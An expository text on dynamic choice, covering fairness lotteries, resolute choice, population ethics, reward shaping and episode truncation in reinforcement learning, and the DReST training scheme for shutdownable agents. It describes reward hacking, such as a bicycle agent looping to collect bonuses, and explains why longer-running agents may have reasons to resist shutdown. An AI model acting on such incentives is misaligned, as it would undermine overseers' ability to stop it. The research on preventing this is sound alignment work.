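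Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* what would be wrong with tossing again. If the mother tossed again only when her daughter won, her son's overall chance would be three-quarters and her daughter's one-quarter. She could give them equal chances by always tossing twice, but then the first toss would have no effect on the outcome.

Bradley and Stefánsson's explanation is that a chance of getting something can be valuable in itself, and that an even chance can be worth more than half the thing. For example, if an even chance is worth 0.6 of a treat to each of the two children, the toss provides the value of 1.2 treats in total, while giving the treat directly to one child provides the value of 1. They also mention a compatible explanation, that the daughter owns the treat once she has won the toss, so her claim would resemble one that rests on a promise.

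In their harder case, the fairer choice does slightly less good. Suppose a parent can give a treat to one child, who would get a benefit of 1, or toss a coin to decide which of two other children gets it, with a benefit of 0.95 to the winner. A parent who wants to spread the chances more evenly may choose the toss. After the toss, giving the treat to the first child would still do slightly more good. A parent who looks only ahead would therefore ignore the result, and one who foresaw this wouldn't toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the toss gave two children a real benefit, which the parent would take away by ignoring the result. As with the unfinished vaccine in Kelly's example, the significance of a past event depends partly on what happens next.

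This parent violates Hammond's consequentialism by following the coin if we describe the consequences only as who gets how much, but can satisfy it if the description also includes whether each child had a fair chance. A useful theory needs some limit on which differences count, though. Without one, Ana could also say that £3,000 after a risky draw is a different consequence from £3,000 without one, and the condition would rule nothing out.

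Bradley and Stefánsson suggest a limit, using an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of one-third, than on black. They would also rather bet on "black or green", which has a known chance of two-thirds, than on "red or green". If they learn that the ball drawn is not green, both choices become a choice between red and black, so they cannot keep to both preferences. Bradley and Stefánsson think it reasonable to change one's mind here. The known chances that made the original bets attractive no longer exist, and sticking to those bets would bring no lasting benefit. The parent, by contrast, can still respect the chances that the children received.

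Gul and Lantto propose instead that a past risk may matter only if it made the available options better or worse. If the lottery you most wanted at the start is still available, and you have no options that you lacked before, you should still be willing to choose it. They prove that, for people with otherwise well-behaved preferences, this requirement is equivalent to a condition called betweenness, under which anyone indifferent between two lotteries must also be indifferent between either of them and any random mixture of the two. Ana's preferences can satisfy betweenness, because surviving the draw improves her options. The mother violates it by preferring the toss. Gul and Lantto set her case aside as a matter of fairness, which may be less relevant to rational choice under uncertainty.

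### What each way of choosing costs

People with preferences like Ana's can choose in different ways. A myopic chooser takes whatever looks best at each moment. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and treats it as a constraint on what she can do now. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

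Suppose Ana starts with a ticket that pays £3,000 if she survives the draw. For £1, a trader offers to swap it for one that gives her an 80 per cent chance of £4,000 if she survives. After the draw, he will let her swap back for another £1.

| Ana's approach | Before the draw | If she survives | Result if she survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays £1 to change | Pays £1 to change back | £3,000, less £2 |
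| Sophisticated | Keeps her ticket | Keeps her ticket | £3,000 |
| Resolute | Pays £1 to change | Keeps the gamble | 80% chance of £4,000, less £1 |

Myopic Ana loses money whatever happens, since she is £1 down even if the draw eliminates her. Sophisticated Ana avoids the loss but gives up the plan she prefers at the start, and would have reason to pay for a version of the second ticket that she could not change back. Resolute Ana can follow that plan without such a ticket. If she survives the draw, however, she faces the same options as a newcomer with the same tastes. The newcomer would take the £3,000, but Ana turns it down because of the draw, even though it is over.

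The mother's preference for fairness also gives her a reason to avoid free information. If she learns how the coin landed before deciding which child is heads, the toss can no longer give them equal chances. Critics often treat such avoidance as a sign of irrationality. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that we should expect it from someone who cares about chances, so it cannot show that caring about them is irrational.

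McClennen and David Gauthier argue that being rational means following the method of deliberation that best serves your concerns, even if it sometimes requires an action that doesn't serve them best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates their view with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You will be paid before it is time to drink, and you can keep the money even if you change your mind. But if you expect to change your mind, you probably can't form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen think that you should form it and then drink the toxin. Many people find this implausible, because by the afternoon drinking would bring you only a day of illness. Nozick's defence of honouring sunk costs met a similar objection.

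*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) includes a section on independence and another arguing against resolute choice. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) challenges the claim that sure losses show that preferences must be separable. Its argument depends on whether people care about risky prospects for their own sake or only for the outcomes they may bring. If Ana cares about the prospects themselves, her trades give her prospects she values, and the lost money does not prove that she has failed by her own standards. If she cares only about outcomes, she can avoid the harmful sequence of trades without adopting separable preferences. A sure loss is still a good reason for her to act differently, but it does not show that she has to change her preferences.

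### Does an earlier plan have authority?

Resolute choice gives an earlier decision authority over a later one. In *Time-slice rationality* (2015), Brian Hedden denies that rationality fundamentally involves any such authority. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* explains that a synchronic requirement concerns how things ought to be at one time, and a diachronic requirement concerns how they ought to be across time. Hedden holds that all fundamental requirements of rationality are synchronic. Podgorski (2016), a critic, quotes Hedden's informal version: when judging rationality, the relation between you now and you yesterday is not importantly different from the relation between two people.

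Suppose you are deciding whether to take an umbrella. A diachronic theory may require you to start with yesterday's beliefs about the weather and adjust them for what you have learned since. On Hedden's view, you should believe whatever your present evidence supports. That evidence includes your memory of yesterday's forecast, but what you believed yesterday has no further bearing on what you should believe now. Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, develops a similar view that also covers actions, on which what you may rationally do depends on your mental states when you act.

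On this view, even myopic Ana may be rational. She acts sensibly on each occasion, and her overall loss is like the loss two people can suffer when they fail to cooperate. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* uses Hedden's view to question whether rationality requires dynamic consistency. The drawback is that we can no longer criticise Ana for the sequence as a whole, although most people would think it was a mistake to pay twice to end up where she started.

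Michael Bratman, by contrast, thinks we are under some rational pressure to carry out our plans unless there is a problem with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better and they are not equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain, and at its foot he may reasonably turn back for the same reason. But turning back is worse than never having set out, since he has already damaged his son's trust. On Bratman's principle, Abraham would keep to his plan. A time-slice theorist could accept each decision separately and regard the damaged trust as a fact Abraham cannot change.

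Bratman also thinks a planner should consider how they will look back on their choice when the plan is over. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he turns it up one setting, but can never permanently turn it down again. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go one higher, although the highest settings are agonising. Bratman would have him choose a stopping point and keep to it, because he would later regret going on. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that he doesn't need a plan and only has to stop in time. In their view, his goal of avoiding agony permits him to turn down $10,000 at some point even though he would prefer to take it.

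Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), considers resolutions, which are intentions people form to resist temptations they expect. Someone who has resolved not to drink at a party may sincerely judge, once there, that one drink would be fine. If they reopened the question, they might have to act on this new judgement. Holton thinks it can be rational not to reopen it, since the resolution was meant for exactly this situation. He does not say that people should never reconsider. If an emergency at the party changed what they had reason to do, the resolution would not have been made with that in mind.

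These views may appear to give past decisions more authority than they do. Someone who formed an intention last week usually still has it, so a time-slice theorist can take it into account as a present mental state. The reasons for keeping to it also often concern the future, such as avoiding regret or staying sober tonight. To test whether the past decision itself matters, we can compare someone who resolved not to drink with someone who falsely remembers doing so and now has the same intention. If both have the same reason not to drink, that reason, unlike the reason to keep a promise, does not depend on what actually happened.

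A smaller dispute concerns unfinished plans. Someone who intends to visit a friend in June still has to decide when and how to travel. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one diachronic norm, which requires people to fill in the details of such plans. But it also considers whether requirements on a single moment could explain this. Hedden allows that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, if they derive from more fundamental synchronic ones.

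### The utilities of the dead

Separability also matters in population ethics, which compares possible worlds that may contain different people. Here the finished events are whole lives. Suppose we are choosing between two futures, and some people have already died. Their lives went the same way whichever we choose. The axiom of independence of the utilities of the dead requires us to rank the futures the same way however well or badly those lives went.

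Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, use this axiom to characterise a family of principles called critical-level generalised utilitarianism. These principles measure the value of a population by

V = Σᵢ [g(uᵢ) − g(c)]

where uᵢ is person i's lifetime utility, or how well their whole life goes. The function g always increases with utility, and c is the critical level, the utility at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Each dead person contributes the same amount to the value of both futures, so the contributions of the dead cancel.

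If g(u) = u and c = 0, where 0 is the utility of a life that is neutral for the person living it, the result is total utilitarianism. A function g that rises more slowly at higher levels gives extra weight to people whose lives go badly. The axiom excludes average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average utility. Blackorby and colleagues also show that social discounting, or giving less weight to people's utility because it comes later, is impossible if only utilities determine the ranking.

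Their axiom still allows some of history to matter. In the working-paper version, *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), they claim that a principle is ethically acceptable only if it takes history into account to some extent. Averaging welfare only over people alive now shows why one might think so. If one person has a welfare of 8 and another has 4, the average is 6, but it rises to 8 if the second person dies. Counting the lifetime utility of everyone, including the dead, avoids the implication that killing people with below-average lives automatically makes things better.

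With lifetime utilities, the earlier part of an ongoing life can also affect what we should do. Suppose g(u) is the square root of u, and we can give 5 units of future welfare to one of two people. Their lives will otherwise have totals of 40 and 10, most of which they have already received. Helping the first person raises the value by √45 − √40, or 0.38, and helping the second raises it by √15 − √10, or 0.71, so we should help the second, whose life has gone worse. Under the same principle, their earlier fortunes don't affect later choices once both people have died.

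### The Egyptology objection

Average utilitarianism makes the value of a new life depend on how well other lives have gone, including those that ended long ago. Suppose 100 people have lived and we can add one person with a welfare of 5. If the past people averaged 8, the new average is

(100 × 8 + 5)/101 ≈ 7.97

so adding the person makes the world worse. If they averaged 2, the new average is

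(100 × 2 + 5)/101 ≈ 2.03

so it makes the world better. The new person's life is the same in both cases and affects nobody else. Parfit, crediting Jeff McMahan, objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. A total utilitarian counts the new life as adding 5 either way. With a critical level of 3 and g(u) equal to u, it adds 2 either way.

The past can also reverse a choice between two future populations. Suppose we can add either one person at 7 or three people at 5. If the 100 past people averaged 8, the averages would be 7.99 and 7.91, so we should add the one person. If they averaged 2, the averages would be 2.05 and 2.09, so we should add the three.

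*Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) tries to keep much of the average view without this implication by assigning each life to the time it starts, taking the average for each generation, and adding those averages. Ancient Egyptians no longer affect the value of a new life, because the averages of past generations stay the same whatever we do. But the value still depends on other people in the new person's generation, who may be just as unconnected to that person as the Egyptians were.

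Critics have also found that, on this view, an outcome can be better even though everyone is worse off. For example, if two people with welfare levels of 10 and 2 belong to the same generation, the average is 6. If they instead belong to different generations and have levels of 9 and 1, the sum of the two generations' averages is 10.

One could also reply that the past does matter, and that an average view treats it in a fairly orderly way. Adding m people at level u to n people with an average of a changes the average by m(u − a)/(n + m), which is close to m(u − a)/n when n is much larger than m. In that case, the view ranks small additions almost as a critical-level principle would, with the past average as the critical level. Anyone who accepts a critical level has to choose one, and might think the standard people have reached so far is a reasonable choice. But the objection remains that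 discovering more misery in ancient Egypt would lower the standard for children born today.

A stronger reason to give up separability is that the separable principles have their own unwelcome implications. Total utilitarianism leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. A positive critical level avoids this, but then adding a person whose life is worth living can make the world worse. With a critical level of 3, for instance, adding someone with a welfare of 2 is bad even if it harms nobody.

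*The axiomatic approach to population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2003) describes principles that avoid the repugnant conclusion and give priority to lives worth living, but violate an independence condition. Thomas Hurka argued in *Value and Population Size* (1983) that an additional good life matters more when there are few people than when there are many. This is plausible if humanity is close to extinction, but it makes the value of a life depend on how many others there are. Someone who accepts Hurka's idea can leave the dead out of the count, but would then need to explain why it should include people on the other side of the world whom the new person will never affect.

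## How should an unfinished episode be scored against a finished one?

Some training episodes end because the task has succeeded or failed for good, but many stop only because a time limit has run out. Suppose an agent has 50 turns to write a monthly report. In one episode, it submits a poor report after 30 turns and scores 0.4. In another, it reaches turn 50 with the data cleaned and the charts drawn but no report, and scores 0, though five more turns might have earned it 0.9.

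An agent that adds up its scores can ignore those that are already fixed, but they still determine which behaviour training reinforces. If unfinished work earns no credit, the agent may learn to hand in poor reports early.

### Tasks that end and runs that are cut off

An episode terminates when the task ends, and is truncated when the run stops while the task could still continue. The value of the last state is the return the agent can expect from that point on. After termination this value is 0, because there are no more rewards to earn. After truncation it is the same as if the run had continued.

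Many algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means using the current estimate of a state's value in place of rewards the agent has not yet received. When a step earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target y:

y = r, if the task has ended

y = r + γv(s′), otherwise

where v(s′) is the estimated value of the new state. Imagine a robot that earns 1 for every step it stays upright and could walk for ever. With γ at 0.99, walking is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If training stops the robot after 1,000 steps and treats this as the end of the task, the target for the last step is 1. If it treats the stop as a truncation, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A robot that cannot tell step 1,000 from step 500 would receive very different targets for the same posture, and would learn something in between.

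*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the right way to score an episode cut off by a time limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If the agent has only a fixed period in which to earn rewards, nothing after the limit should count, and the agent should be able to see how much time remains. If the trainer uses the limit only to restart the agent from varied positions, the algorithm should add the estimated value of the last state to the rewards already collected. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

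When the time limit is part of the task, the best action can depend on how much time is left, as with the report due by noon. In Pardo and colleagues' simplest example, an agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump, for a total of 1. Jumping one step earlier earns 0, and jumping any earlier earns less. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't follow this plan, so its best option is to stay in A.

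The remaining time can also change how much risk is worth taking. In another of their examples, a car in a slow queue has to reach an exit before time runs out. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance of moving it forward, but also a 10 per cent chance of a crash, which ends the episode. If the car is one place from the exit, it should overtake with one step left but stay in the queue with ten steps left, because staying then gets it to the exit 99.9 per cent of the time. This resembles the agent that gambled to reach a total of 20, but here the best choice depends on the time left and the car's position, not on earlier scores.

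Agents trained under the same time limit can learn different goals depending on how training treats that limit. Pardo and colleagues placed agents on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and every episode stopped after three steps. An agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest reward if it could get there, and otherwise stayed still to avoid the penalty. An agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to head for the 50 from anywhere on the grid. A standard agent, which treated the limit as the end of the task but could not see the remaining time, always headed for the nearest reward, even when it was too far away to reach.

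A similar contrast appeared in experiments with a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for hopping forward. When it had information about its 300-step limit, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This is the right behaviour if the episode ends at 300 steps, but the robot would fall over if the episode continued. With partial-episode bootstrapping, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

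Bootstrapping works only if the estimated values are reliable. If every episode starts in the same place and stops after 200 steps, the agent may never see the states that come later, so its estimates for them may be little more than guesses. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states to reduce this problem.

### Bonuses for progress

Designers often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent may take a very long time to find a distant reward by chance. But the agent can learn to collect the bonuses without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the same bonus repeatedly.

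Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back. Bonuses of this form do not change which policy is best. Any other form of bonus might change it, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

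This guarantee can fail when episodes end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. But suppose the first has a potential of 1,000, the second 10, and the state before them 0. With γ at 0.9, the agent gets 900 for entering the first and 109 for the second. It will choose the wrong one whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

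To see what has gone wrong, we can add up the bonuses over an episode of N steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. This leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_N the last. The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), so this term makes no difference to its choices. But it can affect where the episode ends, and so it has a reason to finish in a state with a high potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the next step normally takes back the potential added by the previous one, and after the last step there is no next step to do this.

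Grześ's solution is to set the potential to 0 at whatever state an episode stops in, even if a time limit ended the episode. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Ng and colleagues had dealt with bonuses for actions taken in a goal state, but the problem comes from the bonus for entering it.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that the agent's actions must not affect the leftover term. Giving every final state the same potential, such as 10, would not always ensure this. If episodes vary in length and γ is below 1, the leftover term γᴺ × 10 is larger for shorter episodes, so the agent would have a reason to finish early.

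The rule about time limits has an exception if the algorithm bootstraps, adding the estimated value of the last state when it cuts off a run. Shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential, so this estimate is v(s_N) − Φ(s_N). The −Φ(s_N) cancels the leftover potential, leaving the original return plus the discounted value of the last state. The designer can therefore keep the usual potential at a truncation if the algorithm adds this estimate, but the potential has to be 0 if the algorithm adds nothing.

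*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only reward is for reaching the goal, setting the final potential to 0 gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, whether it stopped one step away or never left the start. The paper therefore keeps potentials above 0 at the end, accepting that the best policy might change in exchange for faster learning.

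### What people compare when they judge part of a run

Some reward functions are learned from human judgements. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour and chooses the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices. Most stretches stop before the task ends, so this method requires an assumption about how the person takes into account what would have happened next.

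Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three assumptions:

- Partial return is the sum of the rewards within the stretch.
- Cumulative advantage measures how much the agent lost by not playing as well as possible. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the best action available, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The cumulative advantage is the sum over the stretch.
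- Bootstrapped return is the reward within the stretch plus the reward the person expects afterwards.

Suppose two stretches, A and B, start from a state worth 12. In A, the agent collects a reward of 2 and stops beside a goal worth 10. In B, it collects a reward of 4 and stops in a dead end worth 0. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the cumulative advantage is the reward collected plus the value of the last state, minus the value of the first.

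| | Partial return | Cumulative advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 10 − 12 = 0 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| B | 4 | 4 + 0 − 12 = −8 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

B scores higher on partial return, and A scores higher on the other two measures. Those two agree because A and B start from the same state. Suppose a third stretch, C, starts from a state worth only 3, and the agent collects all 3. Its cumulative advantage is 0, which is better than B's −8, but its bootstrapped return is 3, which is worse than B's 4. The measures disagree because cumulative advantage subtracts the value of the starting state, so a bad start doesn't lower the score, while bootstrapped return counts only the result.

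The value of stopping beside the goal also depends on what the agent would do next. If it would reach the goal from there only 10 per cent of the time, A's bootstrapped return is 2 + 1 = 3, so B is better. A person who imagines an expert taking over may overrate A.

There is some evidence that people look ahead. Marklund and Van Roy cite experiments by Christiano and colleagues (2017), who assumed that people judged by partial return. The experiments produced reward functions that gave credit for rewards still to come, which suggests that the people choosing had taken those rewards into account. Knox and colleagues later proposed the cumulative advantage model to describe human choices more accurately.

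An algorithm based on the wrong assumption can learn the wrong reward even from unlimited data. Marklund and Van Roy work out what happens for each combination. In the middle row of the table, the algorithm has an accurate model of the environment.

| How the person chooses | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes cumulative advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
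| Partial return | Aligned | Can be misaligned | Aligned |
| Cumulative advantage | Aligned if the person's beliefs are correct | Aligned if the person's beliefs are correct | Aligned if the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Can be misaligned | Can be misaligned | Aligned |

If people look ahead and the algorithm assumes that they don't, it can overestimate the reward for an action that leads to a good state. Suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5, but in most of the examples the person sees, the first leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so the person usually prefers the examples with the first action, and the algorithm wrongly estimates that this action earns more.

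The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose an agent in a good state can stay, with a reward slightly below zero, or move, with a reward of zero, to a bad state where the reward is −1 at every step. A person who considers only the reward for a single step will prefer the move. An algorithm that treats this preference as already accounting for the consequences will rate moving as the best action, and the agent will end up in the bad state.

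Cumulative advantage has a further problem when people are wrong about the environment. Suppose a robot has to reach treasure on its right, but the person judging it prefers to see it go left, wrongly believing that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid will reappear on the right. An algorithm that uses the real layout, and models the person as knowing it too, will infer that something valuable is on the left. If the person judges by bootstrapped return and the algorithm models them that way, it can attribute the preference to the person's expectations about the future and still learn that they want the treasure.

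False beliefs matter here partly because advantages are closely related to shaping bonuses. In a predictable environment without discounting, each advantage is the ordinary reward plus a bonus equal to the change in state value. The intermediate values cancel when the advantages are summed over an episode, so training on advantages as if they were rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the person is wrong about where an action leads, the bonus uses the value of a state that the robot never reaches, and the values no longer cancel.

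Marklund and Van Roy tested their method with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the shared reward from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short stretches to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both stretches ended in the same state, because the expected future rewards then cancelled. The simulated people chose by bootstrapped return, as the method assumes, so the test shows that the method works when people choose this way, but not that real people do.

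The method also assumes that preferences over complete runs can be represented as a sum of rewards and that the value of the last state does not depend on how the agent got there. A preference for a total of at least 20 would not meet these assumptions unless the state included the running total.

### Language agents that run out of turns

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to carry out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications. An attempt ends when the model declares that it has finished or has used 50 turns. The environment then runs a set of checks and scores the attempt 1 if the task is complete and 0 if not. An attempt that was one turn from success therefore gets the same score as one in which the model wrongly declared success at the start.

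According to Pardo and colleagues, it is right to ignore what would have happened after turn 50 if the agent will have the same limit when deployed. But if the deployed agent could continue the next day, a score of 0 would understate the value of its unfinished work.

Ma and colleagues started from a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes the loss of information worse. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores 0, the model learns nothing from them.

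Ma and colleagues run the checks after every turn and give a bonus of 0.5 times the change in the fraction passed. One task is to move a wake-up alarm to six o'clock and turn off two other alarms. An attempt that only reads the list of alarms scores 0, one that moves the first alarm and turns off one of the others scores 0.33, and one that does everything scores 1.5. The fraction of checks passed acts as a potential, which they deliberately don't set to 0 at the end of the episode. If they did, the scores would be 0, 0 and 1, and the two failed attempts would again be scored the same.

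A successful attempt still scores at least 1 more than any failure, so if some policy can complete the task every time, the bonus doesn't change which policies are best. If none can, a policy that succeeds less often may have a higher expected score. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time and passes no checks when it fails, while another succeeds 40 per cent of the time and passes 90 per cent of the checks when it fails. Their expected scores are 0.75 and 0.87, so training would favour the second. A designer might want this only if partial work is useful.

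The fraction of checks passed also differs from the bootstrapped value of an unfinished attempt, because it measures what the agent has done, not its chance of finishing. An agent might pass two of three checks but make the third impossible to pass.

Scoring unfinished work more generously did not help much by itself. Most of the benefit came from identifying which actions had helped. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, completed 66.3 per cent of the standard test tasks when trained with GRPO alone, 65.4 per cent when the final progress was added to each attempt's score, and 71.5 per cent when the turns that made the progress were also given more credit. For the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, the figures were 75.0, 76.4 and 78.7 per cent.

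### What discounting does to long runs

As in Murphy's example, discounting favours finishing sooner when the reward comes at the end. With γ at 0.95, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.70 at the first turn of an 8-turn attempt but only 0.46 if the attempt takes 16 turns. Ma and colleagues call this a length tax. Each extra turn cuts the credit that earlier turns get from later rewards by 5 per cent, even if the extra turn was necessary.

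Discounting can discourage an agent from finishing an episode when finishing carries a penalty. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a two-step loop. The first step has a reward of −1. The agent can then finish, with a further reward of −1, or receive a reward of γ and return to the start. With γ at 0.9, the undiscounted rewards in each loop add up to −0.1, so looping forever loses an unlimited amount, while finishing on the first pass gives a total of −2. But the discounted return is −1 for looping forever and −1.9 for finishing on the first pass, so an agent that maximises it will never finish.

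Yin and colleagues suggest making the final state's value adjustable instead of fixing it at 0. In this example, any value above 1/γ, or about 1.11, makes finishing the better choice. This value adds the same undiscounted amount to every finished run, so it does not change how those runs' total returns compare.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of discounting by training otherwise identical agents with γ at 0.95 and at 1. Removing the discount raised the completion rate from 68.5 to 71.5 per cent for the smallest model, from 68.2 to 78.2 per cent for the middle one, which has 9 billion parameters, and from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent for the largest. These are averages of three training runs, and the discounted runs varied widely for the two larger models. The following table shows how the middle model did on tasks of different difficulty.

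| Tasks | Average turns, γ = 0.95 | Average turns, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0 | 16.4 | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| Medium | 18.0 | 21.5 | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| Hard | 24.1 | 31.2 | 9.8% | 19.4% |

The discounted agent used fewer turns at every level, but it succeeded on hard tasks only about half as often as the other agent. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to training, which they say removed steps that those tasks needed. In groups where every attempt had succeeded, they found that the shortest attempt received the highest average credit more than 90 per cent of the time with γ at 0.95. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ at 1, this happened in 5 to 16 per cent of groups.

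If we read the discount factor γ as the estimated chance that a run continues after each turn, a γ of 0.95 implies a 5 per cent chance of stopping after each turn and an average length of 20 turns. The actual limit was 50 turns, and the undiscounted middle model used about 31 on hard tasks, so the discount made late rewards look much less certain than they were.

A designer who wants shorter runs because turns cost money could subtract a fixed penalty for each turn. At 0.01 per turn, an 8-turn success would score 0.92 and a 16-turn success 0.84. The penalty would also apply to failures, whereas discounting a final reward of 0 leaves it at 0 however many turns the agent took. But an agent can also learn from this penalty to give up. If a task takes 30 turns and the agent expects to succeed only 20 per cent of the time, it would do better to stop at once.

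## Can a reward that depends on past episodes train an agent that ignores them?

Discount factors and penalties for each turn can make an agent care how long its run lasts. An agent that can achieve more in a longer run may also have a reason to stop people from shutting it down. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train agents that don't have this reason. The reward for a run depends on how long the agent's earlier runs lasted, but the trained agent is supposed to ignore those earlier runs.

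### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley and colleagues want agents to have what they call Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens in a run until shutdown. An agent with POST prefers some runs to others of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths.

Suppose an agent has to analyse some data for an economist and can choose when it will shut down. It can deliver an analysis that scores 3 or 5 if it runs for 50,000 steps, or one that scores 7 or 9 if it runs for 100,000 steps. An agent with POST prefers the 5 to the 3 and the 9 to the 7, but has no preference between the 5 and the 9.

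Preferences here are patterns of behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random. So an agent with POST picks one of the two lengths at random and then reliably delivers the better analysis for that length.

Lacking a preference is different from ranking two options equally. If an agent ranked the short and long runs equally, raising the short run's score from 5 to 6 would make it choose the short run every time, but an agent with POST would still choose at random. The POST agent's preferences therefore violate the completeness axiom, and no single utility function can represent them.

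The agent's preferences are deliberately incomplete. Several theorems suggest that agents with complete preferences will often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown. Such an agent avoids both incentives only if it ranks shutting down and carrying on exactly equally, and almost any change in its situation would make it prefer one to the other.

### How the reward works

To train an agent to have POST, the designer puts it through a series of runs in environments that look the same to it. Each run is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. The reward, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), is lower when the agent keeps choosing the same length. In mini-episode i it is

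reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

where

- c is the score the agent achieves in this mini-episode
- m is the highest score it could have achieved in a run of the length it chose
- k is the number of different lengths available
- a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series in which it chose this length
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs. In the economist's task, a 5 in the short run and a 9 in the long run both count as 1, while the weaker analyses count as 0.6 and 0.78.

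If the agent has already chosen this length more often than it would have by dividing its earlier runs equally among the lengths, the exponent is positive and the reward shrinks. If it has chosen the length less often, the exponent is negative and the reward grows.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always gets the highest possible score. In the first mini-episode, the exponent is 0, so the reward is 1. In the second, repeating the first length gives an exponent of 1 − 1/2 and a reward of 0.9^0.5, or about 0.949. Switching to the other length gives an exponent of 0 − 1/2 and a reward of 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.054.

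| What the agent does | Total for two mini-episodes |
|---|---|
| Repeats the same length | 1.949 |
| Switches to the other length | 2.054 |
| Tosses a fair coin each time | 2.001 on average |

Repeating the same choice loses much more reward in a longer series. Over 32 mini-episodes, an agent that always chose the same length would total 15.9, one that alternated would total 32.9, and one that tossed a coin each time would average 32.7.

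DReST multiplies each run's score by a positive number that depends on the run lengths the agent chose earlier. A better score at a given length therefore always earns more, whatever the agent did before. But after a short run the reward favours a long one, and vice versa, so DReST is not a Markov reward unless the state includes a count of the earlier choices.

### Why the agent must not know what it did before

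If the agent could remember its last mini-episode, it would earn the most reward by alternating between short and long runs. It would then always choose a long run after a short one, which counts as a preference for long runs. The designer therefore has to make sure the agent can't tell one mini-episode from another. Removing its memory is not enough if it can see the mini-episode's number, because it could choose short runs in odd-numbered mini-episodes and long runs in even-numbered ones.

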